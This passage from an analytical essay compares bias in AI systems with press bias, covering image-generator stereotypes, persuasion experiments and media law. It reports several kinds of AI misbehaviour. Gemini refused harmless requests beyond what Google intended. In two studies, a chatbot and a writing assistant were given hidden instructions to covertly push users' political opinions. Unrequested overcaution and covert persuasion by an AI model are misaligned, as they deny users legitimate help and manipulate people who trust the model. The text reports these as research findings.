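Across all 62 jobs, leaving out captions that mentioned sex reduced the average amplification from 12.57 points to 8.66. Seshadri and colleagues then also matched the captions to the prompts by wording. This matters for a word like "president", which in a caption may refer to the head of a local business association, while the model draws a head of state. Both changes together reduced the average to 4.35 points. Using the training captions themselves as prompts reduced it to 0.68.

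The 0.68 is a lower bound, and partly a trivial one, because a caption that mentions a "female mechanic" tells the model which sex to draw. With captions that didn't mention sex, the figure was 2.05 points. The 4.35 points that remained after matching also varied with the prompt, from 1.11 for "a photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "a portrait photo of". Some of this may be true amplification, or it may come from differences between prompts and captions that the matching missed. CLIP could also contribute stereotypes from its own training data, which OpenAI has not published.

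The original gap still affects users. Most people type "an engineer", and women make up 10% of the engineers in the pictures they get, compared with 25% in the model's training pictures. This is mostly because of how people on the web write captions. The developer didn't control that, but chose to train on the captions unchanged. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting them to resemble what users type.

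Similar results from very different developers also suggest that shared data matters more than designers' views. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, generated 56,000 faces with four Western and four Chinese models and classified the faces with FairFace. Both groups of models produced far too many young people, and most of the models produced too many white people compared with the world's population. The Chinese models gave similar results when prompted in Chinese. Young black women made up 1.3% of the faces on average, about a quarter of the share an unbiased generator would produce.

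### Corrections that go too far

Some developers have tried to correct the skew after training. Hammad and Sowah found that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 rewrote every prompt they sent. It turned "A Doctor" into a long description of a South Asian woman in a white coat. When they added an instruction not to change the prompt, DALL-E 3 still rewrote it, this time to describe a Middle Eastern man.

In 28 of the 30 jobs tested, most of the people DALL-E 3 generated were women. Women were 73% of its pilots, compared with 5.8% of real pilots in the cited survey. The amplification formula gives 5.8 − 73, or about −67 points. The rewriting had raised the share of women above both their share of the workforce and an even split. Klassert and colleagues found equal numbers of men and women in the same model's images, so either the size of the correction depends on the jobs and wording, or OpenAI changed it between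 the two tests.

The best-known failure of this kind came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot responded to requests for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 with images of black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. After an outcry, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people and had not restored it when Hammad and Sowah ran their tests.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, gave two causes for Gemini's errors. Google had tuned it to show a range of people, so that a request for football players, for example, would not produce only one ethnic group, but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. In August 2024 Google began to let users generate pictures of people again with a newer model, Imagen 3, starting with paying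 subscribers. It still did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals.

On this account, Google made variety a policy but did not intend the images of soldiers that resulted. The episode shows that a developer's choices can override the skew in the training images, but it is poor evidence that anyone at Google wanted to misrepresent history.

Users can also ask for diversity themselves. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, compared ordinary requests with requests for diversity, using five models and five jobs. People labelled about 500 pictures by hand. Some of the results were:

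| Model and job | Women, ordinary request | Women, diversity request | Asian/black/white, ordinary request | Asian/black/white, diversity request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, chief executive | 70% | 100% | 80/10/10% | 40/20/40% |
| Google's Imagen 4, software engineer | 0% | 90% | 0/0/100% | 70/20/10% |
| xAI's Grok-2, software engineer | 0% | 100% | 10/0/90% | 60/40/0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, nurse | 100% | 100% | 0/0/100% | 0/100/0% |
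| FLUX.1, software engineer | 0% | 43% | 30/0/70% | 33/33/33% |
| FLUX.1, nurse | 100% | 100% | 10/0/90% | 17/0/83% |

When asked for diversity, FLUX.1 diversified its software engineers but hardly changed its nurses. Grok-2 replaced one uniform group of software engineers with another, and Stable Diffusion XL Turbo went from all white nurses to all black ones. This is probably because the models generate each image separately and can't balance the whole set, so a request for diversity shifts each person away from the model's usual output.

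Each percentage comes from ten pictures at most, so small differences mean little. A model that drew women 70% of the time would produce all women in about one of every 35 sets of ten pictures. The changes from none to nine or ten out of ten are too large to be chance.

For ordinary requests, Imagen 4 drew only white men as software engineers, and all its chief executives were white. This suggests that after the Gemini episode Google was no longer adding much variety to images of these jobs, at least through the programming interface.

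### Commercial generators in 2026

Newer commercial models still have strong defaults, though not always the same ones. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four prompts that named no job, such as "a person, photorealistic". Each model generated 1,600 images. Women made up 93.7% of the people in Google's images, while men made up 70.6% of those in OpenAI's. About 96% of the people from both models were white.

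OpenAI's model drew men for 99.2% of the requests for "a human being" but women for 72.5% of the requests for "someone", although the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. The captions people write for pictures could easily differ in this way, but the opinions of OpenAI's staff about men and women would hardly reverse between the two phrases.

Balestri also used DeepFace, which tends to misclassify women as men. That error can't explain Google's result, since it would make the share of women look too low. It could exaggerate the share of men in OpenAI's pictures, but probably not by much. DeepFace labelled 99.5% of Google's pictures of "someone" as women, so it can hardly misclassify many women in polished modern images.

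The evidence on jobs is more limited. Gupta and Brown made 100 pictures with OpenAI's GPT-image-1, 20 for each of five jobs. Its programmers were 80% male, compared with 97% to 100% in the Stable Diffusion versions, but its construction workers were all men. According to *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 jobs when the prompt gave just the job's name, although women are 47.1% of employed Americans. Official figures exist for eight of those 11 jobs, and women are the majority in seven of them.

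A generator that showed every group equally often could still portray them unequally. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 generators, including GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. Every prompt specified the person's sex and ethnic group or nationality, but none mentioned looks. Two programs trained on people's ratings then scored how attractive the faces were, and gave white faces higher scores than black and Nigerian ones for every generator.

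The programs might give white faces higher scores in any picture, so Alvero and colleagues also ran them on photographs of real people. In the photographs, white people scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than black people on one program and 0.38 higher on the other. In the generated pictures, the gaps were 0.61 and 0.74, so the generators widened them by 0.38 and 0.36 relative to the photographs. The photographs are not the models' training data, however, so some of that increase could come from the pictures the developers collected.

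## Experiments on what biased media and biased AI do to their audiences

Biased output can harm people directly, as when a model rejects a job applicant because of their age. It may also change what readers and viewers believe, which is a second way AI systems could amplify bias. Scoring a model's answers or counting the faces in its images can't show whether beliefs change, because people may ignore a slant, recognize it or already share it.

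Researchers measure the effect of biased material by comparing people who encountered it with similar people who didn't. This is hard to do for the press because audiences choose their news. Around 2000, 37.5% of people who watched Fox News, a conservative American channel, called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2% of everyone else. The channel may have persuaded some viewers to become Republicans, or Republicans may have preferred the channel.

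### Fox News and its viewers

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News in October 1996. Cable companies had limited channel space and signed agreements with Fox at different times, so neighbouring towns got the channel in different years. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan used this accident of timing to compare 9,256 towns with and without Fox. Economists later applied the same before-and-after design to Sinclair's stations.

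Between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that got Fox News than in towns that did not. These towns had not been moving towards the Republicans before the channel existed, so cable companies had not simply picked places that were becoming more conservative. Republicans also gained about 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which Fox did not cover, which suggests a general change in political outlook. Part of the effect came from higher turnout. An earlier draft of the paper had found no effect, so the estimate is probably sensitive to the data and methods.

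Those figures are averages for whole towns, including people who never watched. To estimate the effect on viewers, DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated a persuasion rate, which in simplified form is

persuasion rate = gain in vote share / (rise in audience × share of that audience not already Republican)

Suppose the gain was 0.5 points, 10% of a town started watching, and half of those new viewers were not already Republican. The rate would be 0.5 / (10 × 0.5), or 10%. If a stricter definition of watching cut the new audience to 4%, the rate would be 25%. The real estimates also depend on the definition: they are 3% to 8% when the audience includes anyone who remembered watching in the past week, and 11% to 28% when it includes only people whose diaries showed at least half an hour of continuous viewing.

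*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used channel position in the cable line-up as a natural experiment. People watch a channel more if it comes early in the line-up, and its position varies from place to place. Where Fox News's position led people to watch it for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican vote share was 0.3 points higher. Satellite viewers in those areas did not watch more Fox News, so local taste is an unlikely explanation. The 2.5 minutes is an average, which may include a few people who watched for hours. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that removing a partisan channel could change vote shares by up to 6% or 7% in later years, but that figure is a prediction from the paper's model of how viewers choose channels and change their minds.

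In 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers and paid a randomly chosen group of them to watch CNN instead for a month. The participants typically watched about 14 hours of Fox a week, according to Fortune (2022), and 92% were Republicans, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022). By the end of the month, those paid to watch CNN were 5 percentage points more likely than the others to believe that people suffer from long covid, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail.

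In *Priority Theme Spotlight*, an interview with the two researchers, Picot explains their term for the cause, "partisan coverage filtering", in which each network reports the facts that help its side and leaves out the rest. Viewers sceptical enough to discount a loaded phrase still can't correct for a story they never see. The same problem could affect people who get a chatbot answer that gives only one side's arguments. However, the experiment replaced some Fox viewing with CNN, so it can't show how much of the change came from watching less Fox and how much from watching more CNN.

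### Summaries and suggested sentences

Chatbots can slant an answer without telling the reader what to think. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested the effect in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some participants read Wikipedia's account. Others read a summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write as a historian and teacher, or as someone with liberal or conservative opinions. All the summaries were factually accurate.

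The participants then gave their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| What participants read | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |

Readers of the default summary held opinions 0.14 standard deviations to the left of those who read Wikipedia's, half the shift produced by the deliberately liberal summary. If opinions followed a bell curve, this shift would take a reader from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Shu and colleagues describe it as a move from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, but only because the two averages happen to fall on either side of 3.5.

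This is the most direct evidence that a slant nobody requested can affect readers, but it is fairly thin. When the researchers analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summary had no significant effect on any group. Both events were left-wing protests. GPT-4o also framed other events in a liberal way, including race riots, but nobody tested whether those summaries changed readers' opinions. Wikipedia's political articles have had their own slant, so the comparison measures only the difference between two sources.

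Slant may have more influence when people put it into their own words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

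Compared with people writing alone, those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Some of the effect was due to convenience, because it was largest among people who finished quickly. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and their opinions also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction.

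Only 10% of participants who agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed with it, said its suggestions were unbalanced. The researchers had deliberately made the slant extreme, with 86% of the full sentences it suggested taking the intended side, so an ordinary chatbot with a mild lean would probably have less effect.

In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in two further experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, on which people might hold firmer views. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that warning people about the bias beforehand, or telling them about it afterwards, did not reduce the shift. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News' *AI auto-complete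 may subtly shape views on social issues* that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could decide an election. The shift would have to last until polling day and affect votes, but the experiments measured opinions in a survey after the writing task.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Chatbots can be highly persuasive when told to argue a case. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found, in almost 19,000 conversations, that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were also more persuasive than campaign advertisements. But participants in such studies talk about politics because a researcher asked them to, and in ordinary life they might never start the conversation.

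Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a working chatbot with web search, voice and image generation, and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unaltered chatbot. At the end of the eight-week study, one of these two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

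The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the covert arguments' effect across all three questions was just large enough to detect.

The covert arguments were rare. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. If people who never received the argument were unaffected by it, then

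effect on those who received it = effect on the whole group / extra share who received it

Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who received it because they were in that group was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so the difference can't be fully explained by people in the covert group not receiving the argument. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

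Timing accounts for some of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for an argument in the 24 hours before the survey, receiving one had an estimated effect of 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. Velez and colleagues warn against reading that comparison as causal, because these people may differ from the rest, but the result suggests that the effect fades.

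Although this campaign was restrained, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it. A company that argued more often or more forcefully would presumably persuade more people but also be easier to catch.

### What this means for a slant nobody intended

Unlike the chatbot in the covert campaign, a chatbot with an unintended slant is not set up to win an argument, so each answer should be less persuasive. But the slant can appear when a user has asked about politics and wants to read the answer, as in the experiment by Shu and colleagues. The covert campaign's remark about basic income in a conversation about household budgets is easy to skip.

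Users' exposure to slant would still be limited. Velez and colleagues cite figures from late September 2026, when about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues, and about 0.5% concerned elections or voting. If every political conversation were slanted, users would encounter slant somewhat more often than the covert group encountered basic income, but it would be spread over hundreds of subjects, so any one opinion would probably change very little.

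A chatbot's general lean towards one party could move the public as a whole more than scattered opinions do. The covert campaign pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions, so its effects on overall opinion partly cancelled out. A default lean pushes most users the same way, unless the chatbot adapts its answers to their politics. With more than a billion people using AI, even a shift of a fraction of a percentage point could decide a close election. Velez and colleagues make the same point about the small effect they found. But none of these experiments followed people through months of exposure to a chatbot's ordinary slant, so the size of that shift is unknown.

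### Searching for pictures instead of words

Pictures may pass on stereotypes more strongly than text, which can leave out a person's sex. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) compared the two. They first collected 349,500 Google Images pictures for 3,495 jobs and social roles and had people label the faces as male or female. Across the 685 occupations they could match to American labour statistics, men averaged about 57.5% of the people pictured and 54% of the real workers.

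They then had 423 Americans look up 22 occupations each. Some searched for pictures in Google Images and others for written descriptions in Google News. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples or guitars. After each search, participants rated an occupation from −1 (female) to +1 (male).

The people who searched for pictures gave ratings 0.06 further from zero than either of the other groups. Reading about an occupation made no difference compared with looking up apples, probably because most written descriptions did not mention anyone's sex. The effect of pictures was much larger than average for some occupations. Participants who read about models rated the job at −0.32, while those who saw pictures rated it at −0.62.

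Since participants rated each occupation just after choosing a picture for it, some may have been describing the picture rather than a lasting belief. People who had searched for pictures scored higher than the control group on an Implicit Association Test about men and science, and still did three days later, but Guilbeault and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive. The pictures came from the web, but AI image generators produce the same kind of pictures, and many of them show a stronger skew than 57.5% against 54%.

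### Learning from a biased machine

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether people pick up a bias from an AI system that learned it from other people. They showed 50 participants groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

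Glickman and Sharot trained an image classifier on those answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. New participants then did the task and saw the classifier's answer after giving each of their own. They had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time before seeing any of its answers. Once they began seeing them, they chose "more sad" in an average of 56.3% of their first answers, rising to 61.4% in the last round. The bias did not grow when people took the classifier's place.

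The classifier exaggerated the bias because the participants' answers were inconsistent. Suppose people answer at random but say "sad" 53% of the time. A program can predict their answers most accurately by always saying "sad", which will be right 53% of the time. When Glickman and Sharot trained a classifier on random answers of this kind, it always said "sad". When they trained one on accurate answers with the same 3-point bias, the bias stayed at 3 points.

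That mechanism applies to programs that pick the most likely label, such as software that accepts or rejects job applicants. It applies less clearly to an image generator, which can produce a mixture of people that roughly matches its training pictures. For Stable Diffusion, most of the apparent amplification disappeared when Seshadri, Singh and Elazar compared its pictures with training pictures whose captions were similar to the prompts.

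Glickman and Sharot also ran an experiment on stereotypes, using Stable Diffusion to generate portraits of a "financial manager". White men appeared in 85% of the portraits, although men of all ethnic groups make up 44.3% of American financial managers. Participants looked at six real faces, one man and one woman from each of three ethnic groups, and picked the likeliest financial manager. Then they saw the generated portraits, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. The share who picked the white man rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two changes is about 7 percentage points.

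The experiment did not include photographs from a magazine with the same proportion of white men, so it can't rule out that they might have had the same effect. The study also calls the process a feedback loop, which goes a little further than the evidence. Bias passed from people to a machine and on to other people, but nobody trained a second machine on the last group's judgements to see whether the bias kept growing. In another task, people who worked with an accurate program became more accurate, so learning from a machine can also reduce people's errors.

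### Why the effect sizes are hard to compare

One conversation with a chatbot moved 21% of people and Fox moved 0.5% of a town, but the two studies measured these effects too differently to show that the chatbot is far more powerful. DellaVigna and Kaplan counted votes in real elections, while Velez and colleagues treated survey answers as votes on an imaginary proposal. Agreeing with a chatbot in a survey has no consequences, and people may not vote the way they answered. The 0.5% is also a share of the whole town, including everyone who never watched Fox, while the 21% is a share of people whom the researchers had assigned to the conversation.

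The length of exposure differs just as much. Some towns had received Fox for up to four years by the 2000 election, while the history summaries took minutes to read. Dividing each effect by exposure time doesn't make the effects comparable, because they don't grow in proportion to time. Scaling up Martin and Yurukoglu's 0.3 points for 2.5 minutes a week would imply a shift of 101 percentage points for Broockman and Kalla's participants, who watched Fox for 14 hours.

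The influence of a slanted source also depends on whether people chose it. Fox viewers chose to watch once the channel was available, and many already agreed with it. An experiment that assigns people to a slanted source includes many who would never have picked it, and they may be the easiest to persuade or the quickest to dismiss it. Broockman told PolitiFact that partisan media have power partly because "consumers don't want to watch alternatives". If users come to choose a chatbot that shares their politics, experiments that assign chatbots will be a poor guide to its influence.

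A fairer comparison would be to randomly give a chatbot's existing users either its normal version or one trained to treat both sides evenly, let them use it as they like for a year, and then check how they voted. For the largest chatbots, only the companies that run them could run this experiment.

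## How bias in AI systems differs from bias in the press

Newspapers and chatbots can lean the same way for the same reasons, but they differ in who can change the text, who can read it and who notices a mistake. Researchers have documented some of these differences, while others are plausible but untested.

### Owners, staff and edited instructions

A newspaper owner who wants to change the paper's politics has to work through staff, who can stall, refuse, resign or talk to a rival paper. A chatbot's owner needs only a few people to edit its instructions or retrain the model. In July 2025 a user of X asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, published by the American policy institute Brookings, reports that Grok's owner, Elon Musk, apologised for the "idiotic response"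 and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version named birth rates too low to replace the population as the biggest threat.

The speed and reach of such a change are well documented, but there is little evidence that newsrooms protect against it. The political journalists in Srinivasan's study adapted almost completely to their outlets, and Sinclair moved its new stations to the right despite any resistance from their newsrooms. AI companies also employ people who can object. Nobody has measured how often staff in either industry block a political order from the owner, so the claim that newsrooms resist better is untested.

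Chatbot owners don't always get the political slant they ask for, either. Brookings found that Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass, but a quiz from the Pew Research Center still classed it as an "establishment liberal".

### Sources without a known political line

People who buy the *Washington Times* probably know that it is conservative and can allow for that. A chatbot's answer comes with a company's name but usually no declared politics. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, few people noticed an extreme slant in the sentences an assistant suggested, but when Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked Americans to look for a slant, most found one. Readers can apparently see a slant when told to check for it. It is a reasonable guess that the missing label makes a slant more persuasive, but to find out, researchers would have to show people the same text under a partisan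 newspaper's name and as a chatbot's answer.

Newspapers can hide their politics too. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism (2022) has tracked Metric Media, a network of more than 1,200 websites that look like local news outlets. NPR's *Right-wing “zombie” papers attack Illinois Democrats ahead of elections* (2022) describes printed papers, mailed to voters, that attacked Democratic candidates. Democrats' supporters have done the same. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) reports at least 51 locally branded sites that mixed local sports coverage with slanted political news.

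Chatbots now pass such material on to their users. In September 2026 NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sources, published an audit of seven chatbots' answers to election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites that pose as local news. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and that only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

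Judging by the percentages, each chatbot answered 24 questions, and 81 answers cited a partisan site. ChatGPT cited one in 17 of its answers and Grok in 7, a gap too large to be explained by chance alone. The chatbots in between are hard to rank, since one answer changes a score by about four percentage points. Left-leaning sites appeared in 61 answers and right-leaning ones in 20. This difference may reflect how much there was to find rather than political favouritism, since NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period.

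The audit doesn't show how often chatbots cite these sites in general, because NewsGuard built the questions around them. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result. It charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. In June, NewsGuard (2026) launched its own chatbot, which draws only on publishers NewsGuard has approved and competes with the chatbots it audits. But it is easy to check whether an answer links to a particular site, so there is less room for bias here than in a judgement about tone.

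NPR found much the same with a different set of sites. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT cited a network of unknown origin in 19 of its answers about competitive races for Congress, or around half. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat, Sean McCann, first and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, whose 16 published stories were all about McCann.

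This can happen without anyone at OpenAI favouring McCann. The slant comes from whoever runs the *Beacon*. A visitor to the site would get a clue to it from seeing 16 stories about one man, but a ChatGPT user doesn't get that clue. OpenAI does decide how its search tool treats unfamiliar sites, though, and Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that Google's products avoided promoting the same network.

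Bias in the press and bias in AI systems are therefore partly the same problem. Waight and colleagues showed that scripted Chinese newspaper articles can shift a model during training, and the fake local papers reach users through web search without any training. AI now also affects the press, because propagandists use it to write more of the articles that chatbots may later find.

### Shared pages and private answers

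Everyone who buys a newspaper, including its rivals and the politicians it covers, gets the same text. Gentzkow and Shapiro relied on this to measure newspapers' slant. Only the user and the company see a chatbot's answer, and the same question may get a different answer tomorrow. That is why the Princeton team had to ask volunteers to install a browser extension, and why nobody can repeat Timoneda's test of Grok 3.

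Because conversations with a chatbot are private, it can also express different political views to different people. A newspaper that supported abortion rights in the copies it sold to liberals and opposed them in the copies it sold to conservatives would soon be caught. In Timoneda's scripted conversations, GPT-5.5 came closer to doing this than most newspapers could. But the Princeton team found that memory had only a small effect in real accounts, so nobody has yet shown that a chatbot's slant varies much from user to user in ordinary use.

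News websites can also change an article without announcing it, and they show different headlines to different visitors. But each article has a public address, so outsiders can save copies and compare them. A chatbot's answer has no public address unless the user shares it.

### Hundreds of newspapers, a handful of models

A few chatbots could spread one slant across a country in a way that hundreds of newspapers could not. How much the number matters depends on whether the outlets lean the same way. Suppose *n* outlets have equal audiences, each one's slant varies around zero with a standard deviation of σ, and any two outlets' slants have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the average slant that the public receives is

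σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / *n*)

Let σ be the standard deviation of a single outlet's slant. With 400 outlets whose slants are unrelated, the standard deviation of their average slant is 0.05σ, because left and right leans mostly cancel out. With six outlets it is 0.41σ, about eight times as large. But if the correlation between outlets' slants is 0.5, increasing the number of outlets from six to 400 only reduces it from 0.76σ to 0.71σ.

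There is strong evidence that models share slants and errors. Most models researchers have tested lean left by default, and post-training makes different models more likely to reject the same job applicants. By contrast, American newspapers' slants follow the politics of their local readers, so a conservative paper in one town offsets a liberal one in another.

The effect on the public is less certain. News was already concentrated in the 1970s, when three networks supplied most of the national television news Americans watched and many towns had a single daily paper. Most people also still get their news from sources other than chatbots. Novaknown cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 13% of American adults said they used chatbots for news.

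### Finding and correcting errors

When a newspaper makes a mistake, the people in the story can see it and complain, and the paper can print a correction for the same readers, though it seldom does. Scott Maier's *Setting the Record Straight* (2007) looked at articles in ten American dailies in which people quoted or described had found factual errors. The papers had corrected fewer than 2% of those articles.

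Chatbots make many errors too, often in answers seen only by the person who asked, who didn't know the answer. Forum AI, a company run by a former head of news partnerships at Meta, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). If that is right, readers who trust answers because their sources look good will miss many of these errors.

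Chatbots can still handle foreign propaganda better than search engines do. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The six most widely used chatbots in the United States corrected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. Search engines failed to challenge it more often than the chatbots did, even though a search engine passed if at least one relevant link on its first page did not repeat the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both.

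That success may depend on journalists having checked the stories first. NewsGuard had written fact-checks of all 15 stories, and if the chatbots could find those online, the test was easier than a question about a new rumour. NPR cites work by Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, showing that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Those conditions exist in a town whose newspaper has closed, where a fake local paper also has the least competition.

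After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that its Bing search engine had failed, Bing stopped generating summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some responses. Companies can thus fix an error for all users at once, while a newspaper can't change an edition it has already printed. But people who had already read the faulty summaries would not learn of the change, and outsiders have no list of corrections to consult. Errors in private answers are also harder for outsiders to see. No study has shown that such errors last longer or mislead more people than uncorrected errors in newspapers.

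### The case that little is new

A sceptic can find a precedent in the press for almost every kind of bias in AI systems, and can argue that the debate compares chatbots with an impartial press that never existed. Wack told NPR that unbiased information "was never really a state of affairs". Sinclair's owners changed the politics of local news long before Musk complained about Grok. Reporters who keep calling the same male experts produce a stereotype, even if nobody in the newsroom believes it. Newspapers tailor their slant to their readers, much as chatbots learn to please their raters and users.

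This argument is mostly right about the causes of bias but less convincing about the checks on it. Readers could switch papers, rivals could quote an unfair article, and scholars could count the words it used. These checks all depended on people being able to see what others were reading.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall argues that AI differs from the press in three ways: people treat it as an adviser rather than a broadcaster, they can't see how it put an answer together, and it increasingly acts on their behalf. The evidence for the first is mixed. A single open conversation moved opinions a good deal in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, but eight weeks of occasional covert arguments hardly moved them. AI systems are opaque, but newspaper readers can't see how editors make their decisions either.

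A precedent for Hall's point about action is much harder to find. A newspaper that always pictures young women as assistants can affect a job applicant only by influencing an employer. A model that screens applications can reject the applicant directly, without changing anyone's beliefs, and the employer may never see the CV. The hiring audits show that models treat matched applicants differently in tests, but they don't show how many real people have lost interviews as a result.

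### Laws on political balance

American law has required balance from broadcasters but not from newspapers. Under the fairness doctrine of 1949, licensed stations had to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. The main justification was the limited number of frequencies, which the Supreme Court accepted in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* in 1969. Critics believed that many stations avoided controversy so they wouldn't owe airtime to every side. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses stations, repealed the doctrine in 1987, partly because Americans by then had so many other sources of news. A chatbot that refuses all political questions meets a demand for balance as critics believed those stations did, by avoiding controversy.

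In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that entitled political candidates to a free reply in any newspaper that had attacked them. Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the state legislature, argued that a few owners controlled what the public could read. The court took his argument seriously but held that the government can't tell editors what to print. Anyone who wants to regulate chatbots because there are only a few of them will have to explain why his argument should succeed now.

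*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how social media companies remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court returned both cases to lower courts without finally ruling on the laws, but the majority wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to promote its own idea of ideological balance. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether the Constitution protects a decision that a company leaves to an AI system, since perhaps no person made it.

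Neither case settles whether a chatbot's answers are its developer's speech. If courts look for human choices, the source of a slant could matter in law. A company that writes down how its model should discuss abortion has made something like an editorial decision. It would be harder for the company to claim that a slant was an editorial decision if the model picked it up from the web and the staff never wanted it.

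The federal government has more freedom when it is the customer. President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", limits agencies to language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. An instruction like those xAI gave Grok could break that rule if xAI kept it secret. Slant that a model picks up from its training text would not break the rule, even though the training experiments suggest that such text explains much of the slant researchers have measured.

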